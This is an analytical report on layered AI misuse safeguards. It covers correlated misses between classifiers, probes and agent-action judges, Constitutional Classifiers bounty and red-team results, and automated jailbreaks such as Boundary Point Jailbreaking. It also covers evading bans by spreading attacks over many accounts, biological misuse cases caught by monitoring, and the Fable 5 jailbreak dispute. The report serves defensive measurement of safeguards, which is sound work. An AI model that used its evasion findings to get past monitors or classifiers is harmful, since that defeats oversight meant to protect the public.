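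Each classifier adds false alarms, so keeping the combined false alarm rate at 1% meant setting every classifier to flag fewer messages, and each then caught fewer harmful ones. At their original thresholds, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together let through only 108 of the 344, but they flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages. With that rate back at 1%, they let through 163.

The pair, which let 108 through, should be compared with a single classifier that raises about as many false alarms. At a false-alarm budget of 2%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let 112 through. Nearly all of the pair's apparent gain therefore came from flagging more messages, and a developer could have achieved that without adding a second classifier. These comparisons are slightly rough because gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts vary between runs. In the tests at different thresholds, it let 162 through at 1% rather than 153.

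The seven-classifier result is also weaker evidence against stacking than it appears. The researchers tightened both thresholds in each pair equally, so a weak classifier used as much of the budget as a strong one. Any stack could match the best classifier by giving it the whole budget and switching the others off. The researchers also tried averaging the two classifiers' rankings of each request instead of blocking a request whenever either classifier flagged it. This brought WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard down to 133, the only one of 21 pairs to beat the best classifier alone. Stacking can help, but the classifiers have to be good and the method of combining them matters.

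The pairs' misses on the 344 requests were close to independent. Across the 21 pairs, the number of requests that got past both layers was between 1% below and 13% above what multiplying the two layers' miss rates on those requests would predict. This is consistent with a shared weakness, because every layer fails often on these hard requests, even though the layers fail more or less separately within the group. A developer who measured only the correlation on these requests would find it reassuringly low, while roughly half of them or more were getting through.

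### Retraining a classifier to look past the wording

Training might remove the shared weakness if it comes from relying on explicit wording. The researchers retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 in their least explicit form. The researchers reset the threshold each time so that the classifier again flagged about 1% of ordinary messages.

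| Training examples | Answered requests caught | False alarms on harmless requests with indirect wording | False alarms on harmless requests containing an alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
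| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The first three rows also used ordinary harmless messages or no new data, so nothing taught the classifier that indirect wording can be harmless. When all the indirect examples were harmful, it learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. When both the harmful and the harmless examples came at every level, wording no longer helped to tell them apart, and most of those false alarms disappeared. The original classifier could not have reached 89% by loosening its threshold. Even when it flagged 10% of ordinary messages, it caught only 68% of the answered requests.

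A more obvious remedy made detection worse. The researchers took the classifier trained on harmful requests in their original wording and added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to its training data. The share of answered requests it caught fell from 42% to 4%, because the harmless examples share a style with many disguised harmful requests and the classifier learned to disregard that style. Developers who want fewer false refusals have good reason to collect this kind of data, and they could weaken a layer without noticing if they then tested it only on explicit requests.

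The 89% is probably close to a best case, because the test requests came from the same sources and the same rewriting process as the training requests. On 24 other sets of harmful requests, the average share caught rose less, from 44% to 55%. Retraining Llama Guard 3 in the same way raised the share it caught from 5% to 91%, but it then flagged 30% of harmless requests containing an alarming word. The extra examples and penalty cut that to 13%, which would still be a serious problem in a field such as toxicology, where alarming words are routine.

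### Three different meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that measurements of overlap have gone wrong partly because "failing together" can mean three things:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviors | Attack each safeguard separately and compare the harmful behaviors that the attacks obtained | Whether the same kinds of harm are within reach behind both safeguards |
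| Shared missed inputs | Give every safeguard the same inputs and compare what each one lets through | The overlap that the formula for joint miss rates requires |
| Failure rate of the assembled system | Attack all the safeguards while they run together | How much protection the stack gives against that attack |

They measured all three for seven safeguards around two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards were two statistical filters for unusual text, two probes, a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers, an added instruction encouraging refusal, and a component that runs several altered copies of a request and follows the majority. An automated program tried to elicit each of 100 harmful behaviors, and they ran the whole search three times.

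#### The same behaviors

Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, leaves 15 pairs of safeguards. On Vicuna, their correlations for vulnerable behaviors ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these correlations would suggest that the safeguards share a serious weakness.

But the researchers also attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguards. The lists of behaviors obtained in those runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620, with the three values spread over 0.094. The highest correlation for any pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, so no pair agreed detectably more than two repeat runs on the bare model. A correlation of about 0.6 is still high, so these results don't show that the safeguards are independent. But the overlap can't be attributed to the choice of safeguards from this experiment, because much the same overlap appears with none installed.

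Most of the overlap arose because some behaviors are much easier to get out of Vicuna than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect of this difference in difficulty in two ways. Adjusting for how often each behavior succeeded against the bare model cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. A statistical model in which difficulty was the only thing the safeguards shared predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. The share explained by difficulty depends on the model and the attack. By the first method, it was only 34% on Llama 2, and 48% on Vicuna under a different automated attack.

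Measuring the baseline takes care. On Llama 2, two runs gave a baseline of 0.504, which no pair of safeguards exceeded. A third run lowered the average to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded, so the comparison was too unstable to use. The runs also have to start from different random points. If two safeguards have no effect and their searches start identically, the searches will proceed identically, and the safeguards will appear to share every weakness. An earlier version of the researchers' work had this flaw.

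#### The same inputs

For the second quantity, the researchers collected 800 attack inputs from all the searches on Vicuna and tested every safeguard on all of them. One of the statistical filters and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the inputs, so both returned Vicuna's own answers every time. Scoring the bare model on the same inputs showed this, since both safeguards also had a correlation of 1 with the bare model.

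On Llama 2, by contrast, a probe's block rate overstated the protection it added. The probe blocked 514 of 800 inputs (64%), but the pattern of successful attacks was almost the same with and without it (correlation 0.965), because the inputs it blocked would mostly have failed anyway. A statistical filter that blocked only 295 inputs changed the outcome much more. This is the same double counting as in the September study, here with different models, different safeguards and an automated attacker.

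#### The assembled system

The researchers predicted how the six safeguards other than the guard model would perform together on Vicuna by counting the behaviors on which all six had failed separately. They predicted that 47.3% of attempts would succeed, but 57.3% succeeded when they attacked the assembled stack. The strongest of the six let through 64.7% on its own, so stacking lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points instead of the predicted 17.4. On Llama 2, they predicted a success rate of 1.3% and measured 6.3%. None of the four pairs they attacked on Vicuna did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

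Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but luck in the search probably explains a good part of it too. The prediction counts a behavior only if every separate search obtained it, and a search sometimes fails by chance. Two runs against Vicuna with no added safeguards each succeeded on 74% of behaviors, and with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict 67% even with no safeguards, when the true rate is 74%. That 7-point gap is about as large as the 7- to 9-point gaps for the four real pairs. Whatever the cause, the prediction overstates the stack's protection, but the gap alone is weak evidence that safeguards interfere with each other.

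The false refusals give much clearer evidence of interference. The separate tests implied that the whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The difference came from 23 of the 100 harmless requests, which no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or how it produces an answer, so combining them can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Luck can't explain the gap, because the harmless requests involved no search and the gap was identical in all three runs.

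Adding the guard model cut the success rate of attacks on the Vicuna stack to 2.3%, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone. There were too few successes for this difference to be meaningful. The guard model's own result also depended heavily on the attacker, since it let through 19% under the other automated attack, even though that attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that any measure of overlap applies only to a particular combination of stack, attacker and model.

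They also acknowledge a limitation that matters a great deal for weapons. Their method works when safeguards fail fairly often, but if a safeguard almost never fails against the available attacks, there are too few misses to tell whether they coincide with another layer's. Developers most want to rely on safeguards that rarely fail. The study also used single exchanges and small models from 2023, and its grading was imperfect, although replacing some of the automated grades with one researcher's judgments did not change the finding about pairs.

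### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang tested gates that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as running a command, before the agent can carry it out. One gate used fixed rules to match patterns in the text. Four others were AI judges, three based on Anthropic's models and one on OpenAI's. They assessed 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

The rule layer and a judge based on Claude Opus missed the same 7 of the 560, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. A judge based on Claude Haiku and one based on Claude Opus missed the same 29, or 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. The other pairs followed the same pattern. Correlations between the rules and a judge were close to zero, while the typical correlation between two judges was 0.34.

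Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with each other. Adding a layer that works differently seems more promising than adding the same kind of layer from another company.

The result for rules is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Seven shared misses in 560 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang had planned a formal test of independence, which required showing that a miss by one layer changes the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed. All four passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as worthless because a pair of judges that clearly fail together also passed. He detected no correlation, but his results don't rule one out.

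A rule layer whose misses are independent of another layer's can still miss many dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 46 (53%) of 87 dangerous actions in areas that the standard rules did not cover, mostly cloud systems and access credentials, compared with about 6% in the other two collections. On a set of risky commands from another research team, where every layer missed most of the cases, the misses in the pairs of rules and judge were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. When nearly every case is hard for every layer, using a different detection method can't do much to stop the layers from missing the same ones.

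Two practical problems affected the numbers, and other testers should expect them. The first was how to count referrals to human review. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so it missed 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Switching between the two rules reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A referral helps only if someone reads it in time, so the right rule depends on what reviewers a developer has. The second problem was that a different version of Claude Opus from the one requested handled 50 of 112 batches, which the tester found only because the system recorded the version on every call.

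Yang's study tested a fixed list of actions, and no attacker revised them after a gate blocked them. Safeguards that rely on fixed patterns may be especially easy to evade when an attacker can adapt. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's statistical filters blocked every input from one kind of attack and none from another. The 1.3% figure is good evidence about an agent that takes a dangerous action by accident, but much weaker evidence about a person trying to get past the rules. The actions also involved harms such as leaked data and deleted files, not weapons.

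### Why the results seem to conflict

Yang found that layers of different kinds fail on different cases, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that stood out from the rest. Their measurements differ because Yang gave every layer the same actions, while the baseline of 0.620 applies to behaviors obtained in separate attacks. The attacker also matters, because the statistical filters in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocked almost nothing on Vicuna under attack, which left little chance to see whether they catch different cases. Both results could hold for the same stack if rules add independent protection until someone deliberately works around them.

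In the September study, the probes read the model's internal activity and the text classifiers read the request, yet all of them were weaker on the requests Gemma answered. Layers that read different signals can still share a weakness, and combining them doesn't help much if the signals follow the same cue. Fixed rules may have done better in Yang's tests because they don't judge overall harm, but none of the studies tested that explanation.

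Results also differ on whether a bigger stack helps. Six safeguards together beat the best single one on Vicuna, while seven classifiers together did worse than the best one on Gemma. The difference is largely in how many false refusals were allowed. The six-safeguard stack refused 82% of harmless requests, compared with 39% for its most restrictive member and 8% for Vicuna with no safeguards. The September researchers allowed no increase in false alarms on Gemma. Almost any stack looks better than its members if it may refuse more, so a claim that another layer helped is hard to interpret without the false-refusal rate.

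The correlations differ because difficulty varied more in one test set than in the other. Yang's judges saw a mix of easy and hard actions, and that mix is enough to produce correlated misses. The September researchers calculated overlap on 344 requests that were nearly all hard, which removed most of that effect. A developer could get a high or low correlation for the same stack by changing the test set.

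All three studies found that the difficulty of a case accounts for much of the overlap, but they differ on how much. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges run from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers he used to measure difficulty and whether human review counted as a catch. Only the September study proposes a specific explanation for what makes a request difficult. If explicit wording accounts for much of the difficulty, some of the overlap is a flaw in the safeguards that training can reduce. Nobody has yet checked whether wording explains the hard cases in the other two studies.

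The studies agree more firmly that a layer's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Most of the requests Llama Guard 3 caught were ones Gemma had refused, the probe on Llama 2 blocked hundreds of inputs to little effect, and Yang's extra rules caught only what the judges had already caught. Developers can't see any of this from a table that lists a separate miss rate for each layer.

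### A checklist for measuring overlap

The studies support the following procedure for a developer, or for anyone judging a developer's figures:

1. **Use the same inputs for every layer.** Record each layer's verdict on every request, including requests that an earlier layer has already blocked. In normal operation, later layers may never see those requests, so ordinary logs can't supply this record.

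2. **Count only requests the model would answer.** Run the model several times on each request with the other layers off, as the September researchers did with eight samples, and calculate the joint miss rate of those layers on the requests it answers. Repeat this for each model version and each route. A customer's fine-tuned version may answer many requests that the public version refuses, and a classifier that looked redundant on one route may be the main protection on another.

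3. **Measure a baseline without safeguards.** Score the bare model on the shared inputs to expose layers that change nothing. If the test involves an automated attack, run it on the bare model at least three times from different random starting points. Overlap between two safeguards is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the overlap between those runs.

4. **Fix the false-alarm budget for the whole stack.** Choose the budget before testing, and compare the stack with its best single layer at the same budget. The harmless requests should resemble the ones the product will receive. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes had a threshold meant to block 1% of general requests, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests that their benchmark had matched to harmful ones. A developer of a biology safeguard therefore needs harmless biology requests, not just ordinary chat.

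5. **Report counts, definitions and the attacker.** "7 of 560" reveals how little evidence supports a rate of 1.3%. The report should also state whether human review counts as a catch, which model versions ran, and whether anyone adapted to the defenses. If nobody did, the joint miss rate applies to a fixed list of requests, and a developer still has to attack the assembled system to learn how it performs against someone who is trying to get through.

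## Testing the whole system and watching it in use

A joint miss rate measures how often requests from a fixed list get past every layer. Once an adaptive attacker finds a version of a request that works, the same approach may work on every later question, which would raise the miss rate for that person from close to zero to close to 100%. To find out how well a system resists such attackers, testers attack it with every layer running and measure how much effort it takes to get through.

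Block rates also depend heavily on who wrote the requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two collections of attacks on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had refusal training but no classifiers. About 14% of a sample of human testers' attacks succeeded, compared with 86% of a machine-generated collection. Much of the gap arose because the researchers had removed any machine-generated prompt that failed on a model without safeguards, whereas only about 16% of the human testers' prompts worked on such a model. Among attacks that worked on a model without safeguards, refusal training stopped roughly one in seven or eight in both collections. Even that corrected figure doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to succeed.

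The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a red team that attacks developers' safeguards and has broken every model it has tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the team's work, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. For one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards on the biological misuse its developer had specifically defended against, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects.

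The time a team takes to get through the safeguards is a rough measure, as Davies says, because it depends on the team's skill and the tools it already has. But it gives some idea of how many people could put in the time to do it, which a block rate can't.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The best-documented tests of this kind are of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from a written constitution. For the first test, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them participated actively, which the researchers defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times.

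Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To succeed, a tester had to find a single method that got all ten answered with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Over two months the testers put in an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody succeeded. In nine of the 113 reports they submitted, the model answered more than six questions at that level of detail. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

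The testing totaled more than two years of full-time work, but averaged only about 26 hours per active tester. It is therefore much better evidence of what many people can do in a few days than of what one person can do in a year. Testers could also collect their reward for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service, which no company could sell. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of machine-generated attacks, but that rate was measured on a fixed list of attacks. The well-known result of thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak comes from tests of the prototype.

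One report in the first test seemed to show a successful attack. Anthropic traced it to a deployment error that let a short stretch of text reach the user after the output classifier had flagged it. The classifier had worked, so testing it alone would have missed the leak, which was found by attacking the running system.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. No one got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a method that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one it called borderline universal.

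Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack, for two reasons. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and patched the weaknesses they found. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has more than a week, and the demo's result shows that two extra days can make a big difference.

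### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic published in January 2026. The older design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question. The new design judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made the system harder to beat but raised the cost of the classifiers by 50%.

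To reduce compute, the researchers screened traffic in two stages, so that a classifier that needs a lot of compute runs only on traffic flagged by one that needs little. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the main model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

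The researchers tested four systems on eight questions during the project. They counted a high-risk breach when a single method got more than five questions answered in half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk breaches | Attempts by testers | Classifier cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
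| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe as first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute, and it matters for safety because developers can run a classifier on all their traffic if it needs little compute. The improvement in false refusals is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05%, against 0.073% for their own rebuilt version of the older design, though they compare it with the 0.38% from 2025. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist would probably see more refusals than the average user.

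The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, found one high-risk breach after 30 hours, and never got all eight questions answered. But if the final version had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version is probably better than the oldest, but we can't tell from these counts whether it is better than the two intermediate ones. The comparison is also harder because the systems guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

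Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system with separate classifiers. According to a footnote, however, expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program's result therefore applies only to its participants and the tools they had.

The two-stage design should count as one layer, because the second stage checks only what the first passes on, and a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the first stage fails to pass on 2% of harmful requests and the second misses 5% of those it receives. Then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%, get through, which is more than the 5% that the second stage would miss alone. If both stages checked every request, either could block it, and their failures were independent, only 0.1% would get through. The two-stage design does save money, and a developer who spends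 the savings on a better second stage may get better protection overall.

The probe seems to add information that the separate classifiers lack. On past attacks, its scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with a classifier worked better than averaging the two classifiers. This is a rare published measurement of overlap between a frontier developer's own safeguards. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to test the average, so the gain is likely somewhat smaller in practice.

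### Attacks that leave a trail

Two later findings show how quickly a good test result can go out of date. *STACK* (McKenzie, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group FAR.AI and AISI, tested an open-source pipeline on a set of catastrophic-misuse requests. The pipeline stopped every conventional attack but failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for layered defenses. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

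The automated attack took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people, so the result doesn't contradict the company's claims. It does show that the difficulty of inventing an attack is poor long-term protection, because once specialists have invented one, others may be able to use it with much less effort. AISI withheld key details for that reason. OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 also failed, and both companies have added specific countermeasures.

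The attack was conspicuous, which is the more useful finding for defenders. It sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and set off many flags. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. The test therefore measured the classifiers without the later layer of account bans. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of attack, because each one evaluates a single interaction. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

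Checking each request separately misses evidence that builds up across an account. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them will get 0.5 flags on average. Assuming the flags are independent, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 6,000. Five flags on one account are therefore strong evidence of misuse, even though a single flag is very weak evidence. But flags aren't independent for people such as toxicologists, whose harmless work repeatedly triggers the same classifier, so someone still has to review an account before closing it.

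Attackers can respond by spreading their requests over many accounts. If a developer bans an account after 100 flags, an attack that sets off half a million flags would use up 5,000 accounts. Most individuals couldn't get that many, but organizations can. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes companies that copied Claude's abilities through networks of around 5,000 fraudulent accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which each account asks for one harmless-looking piece of a cyberattack. Checking each account separately would find nothing wrong, so the monitor has to connect the accounts.

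### Bounties, patches, retention and bans

Several layers do their work over days or weeks, so a test that lasts an afternoon can't measure them.

After the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic opened another bug bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels 24 hours a day. A bounty attracts people who want money or credit, so it reveals little about attackers who want neither.

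Rapid patching limits how long an attacker can use each jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs 100 hours to find each new one, about as long as the single universal jailbreak took in one of the 2026 tests. At 40 hours a week, the search takes 17.5 days. If the developer patches each jailbreak after five days, the attacker has five days of access for every 17.5 days of searching, or 22% of the time. If patching takes 30 days, the attacker has access 63% of the time. This assumes that the developer learns of each jailbreak, since one that nobody detects or reports stays usable.

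Staff can only notice misuse in records that have been kept. The 30-day retention rule has real downsides for Anthropic's relationships with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even so, 30 days is short compared with a weapons project. Unless staff save what they flag, they will never be able to compare six months of one person's work.

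Account bans are the last step and the easiest to overrate. In one case from the September report, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was working from new subscriptions under fresh identities. A ban is a much bigger obstacle to a person with one account and one credit card than to a business built to survive bans.

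### What monitoring caught in 2026

The September report includes five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence about its own platform before. It doesn't claim that those involved meant harm. All were working scientists or services that supplied them, and the research could have led to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons.

| Case | What the safeguards did | What still got through |
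|---|---|---|
| Covert platform serving virologists, including work to enhance the chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked the grant application, and the block prompted an investigation | Later editorial help with the same research |
| Researcher adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers kept the work off the stronger models | Weeks of help from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Reseller's customer studying the virus family that includes smallpox | No block | A complete grant application, drafted by Claude Opus 5 in about an hour |
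| Researcher building a collection of venom toxins | Largely no block | Most of the work |
| Researcher redesigning toxins for a national program | Largely no block | Most of the work |

The chikungunya case best shows the value of layers that work together, because the block was more useful as a lead for investigators than as a way to stop the requests. The classifier had already stopped them, and a developer interested only in block rates would have recorded a success and not investigated. Anthropic's staff looked further because of the topic and the link to a military institute, and they discovered a service with dozens of scientific users.

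In the bird flu case, a real user got thousands of messages through to weaker models with lighter protection. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical, because those models can't do expert biology.

In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly worked as Anthropic had designed them to, which was to keep known weapons from novices. The toxin researchers were experts working on new molecules, and the pox application focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in work like this, and that the safe way to offer such abilities is through programs for vetted users, supported by retained data. The pox case also weakens the assumption behind ASL-3 that dangerous projects need access over a long period, since the model drafted a full research plan in about an hour.

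These are only the cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish, and where it looked probably shaped what it found. All five involved people getting around its regional restrictions, and Anthropic closed at least three of the accounts for that reason. Someone doing the same work from a permitted country would not have broken that rule. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search also covered a group that already looked suspicious.

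None of the five cases involves the kind of person ASL-3 is mainly meant to guard against, someone with basic technical training and an ordinary account. Few such people may try, the classifiers may discourage them early, or the monitoring may miss them. The published cases would look the same in all three situations.

Developers could learn more by measuring what their monitoring misses. They could do this directly by having testers imitate misuse projects on ordinary accounts, without warning the reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could also estimate the number of missed cases the way ecologists estimate animal populations, by comparing two separate catches. Suppose one search finds 20 cases, a separate search finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's cases, so it probably finds about half of all cases. That implies about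 30 cases in total, of which the two searches found 25 and missed about five. This estimate is too low if both searches rely on the same signals, because they will tend to miss the same cases. Multiplying the miss rates of overlapping layers gives too low a figure for the same reason.

### The June 2026 dispute over a narrow jailbreak

Anthropic has built most of its tests around universal jailbreaks, and its ASL-3 standard excludes other kinds. In June 2026, its two newest models went offline for 18 days because of a jailbreak that the company called "narrow, non-universal".

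Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one instance to write code showing how to exploit one. The export controls that followed barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

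Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Officials thought the company was ignoring a warning. According to Tom's Hardware, the presidential adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem before the government acted. Lawfare also criticized the company for dismissing the government's concerns. According to Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request, told *The Atlantic* that the model was working as intended for defensive purposes.

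*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later provided the most persuasive evidence. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, and suspending the models looks like an overreaction.

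But this argument is about uplift and doesn't depend on the jailbreak being narrow. If the technique had revealed one serious flaw in a power grid's software that no other model could find, it would have been just as narrow and far more dangerous. A universal jailbreak of a weak model could be harmless by comparison. Calling the jailbreak "non-universal" did little to settle the dispute because the government had more reason to ask how much uplift it gave than how broadly it worked.

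The term "universal jailbreak" is also less exact than it sounds. In the 2025 demo, two people got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that their methods weren't universal. In the 2026 tests, a method that got answers to six of eight questions counted as a high-risk breach but not as a universal jailbreak. Before Fable 5's launch, according to CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements may be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's would get a more favorable impression of the safeguards.

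The programmer Simon Willison had raised a related objection to the original 2025 test. He was disappointed that it rewarded only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic usually replies that an attacker needs many answers. That is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as worse, but not to leave the others uncounted, especially when an attacker may be stuck on only one step.

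In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Staff can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is severe enough. CNAS proposed a similar scale the week before the controls ended, with universality as one of four factors.

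Universality still matters in deciding how wide a safeguard's margin should be. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches harmless material. The company says the June jailbreak was of this kind. It narrowed the margin for biology in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research, but gives no figure for how long it withstands a determined attack.

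The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added the classifier aimed at the reported technique. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. But the 99% figure given when the models returned is a block rate, which is weak evidence of how much effort it would take to find the next technique.

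A similar dispute over biology would be harder to resolve. Anthropic could compare models on the Amazon report within two weeks because anyone can run code and see whether it works. Testing whether an answer about a pathogen would really help someone requires trials with experts, like the ones Anthropic ran before releasing Fable 5. Those trials measured how much the whole model helped, not how much a single leaked answer would help.

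## Deciding whether the layers are enough

The time a red team needs to break a system, say 30 hours, only partly determines the risk. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would keep trying, and how much the model would help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) combines these factors for a hypothetical developer whose model is dangerous without its safeguards. Its argument is a useful standard for judging the conclusions that real developers publish about their own safeguards.

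### A safety case for an imaginary developer

The developer's top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, doesn't cause more than a stated amount of expected large-scale harm. The developer chooses this threshold, T, and its unit, such as deaths or dollars a year. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so the claim allows some chance of a catastrophe. Three narrower claims support it:

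- The model can push risk above T only by helping novices along one identified path to a weapon.
- While the safeguards work and the developer follows its own procedures, that help keeps risk below T.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is available.

A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The layers are refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on inputs and outputs, account bans, a jailbreak bounty, and daily retraining on newly discovered jailbreaks.

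To find out how much these layers slow a novice down, experts write a set of harmful requests that together cover the path. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

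A half-hearted red team would make weak safeguards look strong, so Clymer and colleagues give their testers reasons to try hard. The testers earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards and own no stake in the company. They may buy jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could, and they may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. This makes the test easier than a real attack, so its errors should tend to overstate the risk.

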